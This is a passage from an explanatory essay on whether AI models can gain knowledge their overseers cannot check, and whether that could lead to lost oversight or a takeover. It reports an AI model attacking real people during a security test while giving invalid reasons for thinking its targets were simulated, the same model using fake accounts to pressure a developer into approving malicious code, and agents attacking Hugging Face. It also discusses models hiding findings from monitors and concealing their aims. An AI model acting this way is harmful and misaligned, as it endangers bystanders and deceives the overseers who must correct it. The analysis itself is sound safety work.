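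A model can also wrongly believe that it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's security evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulations that recreated the situation. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

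Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since the model could also mistake a real situation for a simulation and behave the same way. Failing a test is therefore still informative when a model knows about testing, although passing one is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

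### New results from reasoning alone

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are mathematical, so finding them required no new measurements. As with the theorems of 2026, their absence from the training data did not prevent their discovery.

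It is unclear how much of the work the models did. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models with the discoveries, but the joint statement credits researchers testing the models. Outsiders can't settle this because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing.

Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. The Record reported in "UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat" (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

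People could check what the models had helped to find, but the developers decided to largely limit that ability to two companies and some government agencies. Restricting access may well be the right decision, since publishing an attack before people can replace the cryptography would help attackers. But it means the public has to trust a small group of overseers, even though the claim is mathematical.

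In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

The HAWK attack was easier to check than the AES result. Green (2026) points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that anyone can run the attack, which takes a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A formal proof would help, but human experts would often still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

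Green's distinction implies that new knowledge from reasoning can be very dangerous even when it is easy to check. If an attack recovers keys, a criminal can easily check that it works too, and so doesn't have to trust the model that found it. In this scenario, the main questions are who looks for such an attack first and what they do with it.

In this case, the developers looked first, because they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. A model that found a cryptographic weakness during other work and didn't mention it would be harder to catch, because overseers would have to notice the relevant calculation among millions of transcripts. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

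Models may soon acquire more knowledge of this kind. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with verifiable answers. Most of the results will probably be harmless. For example, Pogorelec describes how Fable 5.2 completed a calculation about black holes in very small model universes, which had been too laborious for anyone to finish since 2003. But a model trained to find useful mathematics may also find a weakness in a cipher, because both take similar skills.

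### Knowledge that takes experiments

The data limit matters most when a scenario depends on facts about the physical world that nobody has observed. The best-known version of this argument is journalist Timothy B. Lee's 2023 article in Understanding AI, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Lee thinks chess has misled people about AI. A chess program has complete information and fixed rules, so it can improve by calculating further ahead. He argues that most important tasks depend on knowledge that more computing power doesn't supply.

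Lee imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not give her a superhuman understanding, because they would mostly repeat what she already knew. To get further, she would have to make discoveries. Thomas Edison, who said that "everything comes from the outside", tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb.

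Lee applies this to a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a superintelligent AI secretly builds enormous numbers of tiny robots to take over the world. Even if such robots are possible, Lee expects that building them would take years of trial and error, expensive machinery, and a lot of help from people, who won't want to help unless they understand what they are doing and why. Bostrom told him that a smarter designer could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, much as Lego bricks fit together without careful measurement. This is a reasonable reply, but recognising which designs are that tolerant would still take knowledge. The dispute over the falling apple was about a similar question.

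Lee's argument has held up better for some subjects than for others. He suspected that on many tasks AI would level off around human performance once it reached the frontiers of human knowledge. That hasn't happened in mathematics, but mathematics has fixed rules, as chess does, so he could have anticipated this from his own distinction. His argument also fits hacking poorly, because although an attacker can learn by trial and error there too, each trial may take seconds and need no machinery.

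He also concedes that humans have no "special sauce" and that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every cognitive task. He mainly disputes the idea that a single AI could do this so quickly that it takes over. Rocket companies know the most about rockets and chip companies about chips, and weapons manufacturers are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI. This makes a sudden takeover by one system less plausible, but it is much less reassuring about widespread misuse of skills that are already public.

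One reply to Lee is that AI systems can now do the trial and error themselves. The agents in *Unsatz* chose their own experiments and worked out many of the laws of invented worlds, but those worlds were simulations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a result in the physical world, where the new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch in pre-release testing. But as with the proteins that OpenAI's models designed, someone still has to build and test such designs to learn which work.

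AI can reduce the number of experiments. If Edison's 1,600 filament tests had taken a day each, they would have taken more than four years. An adviser who narrowed the list to 50 would have cut this to under two months. But someone would still have had to run those 50 tests and wait for the filaments to burn out.

We also can't rely on people to refuse when they don't understand what they are helping with. In the UK institute's July incident, according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. This weakens Lee's assumption, although such deception seems easier online than in a laboratory, where colleagues and suppliers can see what someone is doing.

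Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons distinguish between old and new knowledge. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

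In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had both reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it was somewhat uncertain about its judgement of Mythos 5.1. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. A sceptic who thinks models can only repeat human knowledge could easily accept that a model could reach CB-1, since people already know how to make the weapons it covers.

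The evidence on Mythos 5.2 is mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which participants, some of them experts, used the model on research scenarios. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

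Lee's argument would predict these weaknesses, because researchers learn which details matter largely by trying things. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but isn't convinced that this kind of testing would catch a sudden improvement in advance. He also wants Anthropic to explain what result would have triggered the threshold.

A trial with beginners also suggests that text alone is not enough. Hong et al. (February 2026), in "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology", studied 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A lack of practical skill was presumably part of the problem.

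Anthropic's judgement about CB-1 concerns people with some technical background and much newer models, so the trial doesn't contradict it. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the help had no effect. The participants were novices, so the trial can't show how much a model would help an expert, which is closer to the concern behind CB-2.

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy on unconventional weapons. They have a point about long chains of events, since a plan with six steps that each succeed half the time will succeed, on average, only once in 64 attempts. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, notes that scientists have recently used AI to produce new viruses, and argues for several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates the danger with a weapon. These positions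 are compatible, because each added layer is another step at which a plan can fail.

Physical work also gives overseers more chances to notice a problem, since it involves equipment, deliveries and other people. Sometimes they can notice one before that work begins. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic spotted and blocked them, but Gounder notes that it did so voluntarily. Nobody can tell from these five cases how many others the company missed.

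### From uncheckable knowledge to lost oversight

People who worry about AI systems learning things their trainers cannot check often have a larger scenario in mind, in which humans gradually lose the ability to correct these systems. The argument for this scenario depends on at least five premises.

- L1. Models have useful knowledge that their overseers lack.
- L2. Overseers cannot check some of this knowledge, or cannot check it in time.
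- L3. Overseers let models act on it anyway.
- L4. Some of these models have aims that their overseers would reject.
- L5. Overseers don't discover those aims by other means until the harm is hard to reverse.
- Conclusion: overseers lose the ability to correct the models.

The evidence for L1 is strong. Neural networks could tell men's retinas from women's before any doctor could, and researchers testing AI models have found weaknesses in cryptography that others had missed. L2 is true of some knowledge, but people could check the most impressive discoveries so far. The evidence for L2 is better where overseers lack time, as with Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, or where the claim is about the model's own aims.

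Lee would presumably doubt L3, because he expects people to refuse to help with projects they don't understand. But people often rely on things they can't check when the alternative is too slow. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for misbehaviour by Claude models. That was a reasonable choice, and people could verify the cases Claude found, but nobody could read all the transcripts it didn't flag.

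L4 doesn't follow from the first three premises. A network that predicts sex from a photograph of the retina has learned something its makers couldn't explain, and nobody suspects it of plotting against them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something their overseers rejected, but they didn't need knowledge that their overseers couldn't check. Such knowledge could make bad aims harder to detect and more harmful, but it isn't evidence that a model has them.

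Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separately claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that affect a model's behaviour generally) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and its assessment of the current models. That assessment is weakened by models' awareness of being tested, which the company lists as a limitation because it may be more common than the company believes.

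The incidents of 2026 support a weak version of L4, in which models sometimes pursue a task by means that their overseers would forbid. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in security tests had made the company less certain. The 2026 incidents are poor evidence for a stronger version of L4, in which a model conceals a lasting aim of its own, because in each case the model seems to have been working on a task that people had given it. But a model that successfully concealed its aims would not appear in a list of known incidents, so the absence of such models from the list is only weak evidence that they do not exist.

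The record on L5 is also mixed. Overseers discovered these incidents, but one took them about seven months to find, and it helped that the models' actions were ordinary enough to recognise as break-ins. If a model used knowledge its overseers lacked, they might read the right transcript and see nothing wrong.

Uncheckable knowledge can also do harm without L4. A model with good aims might recommend a medical treatment for reasons no doctor can follow, and be wrong. Overseers could withdraw the treatment once patients got worse, because the model would have no reason to stop them, but some harm might already be permanent.
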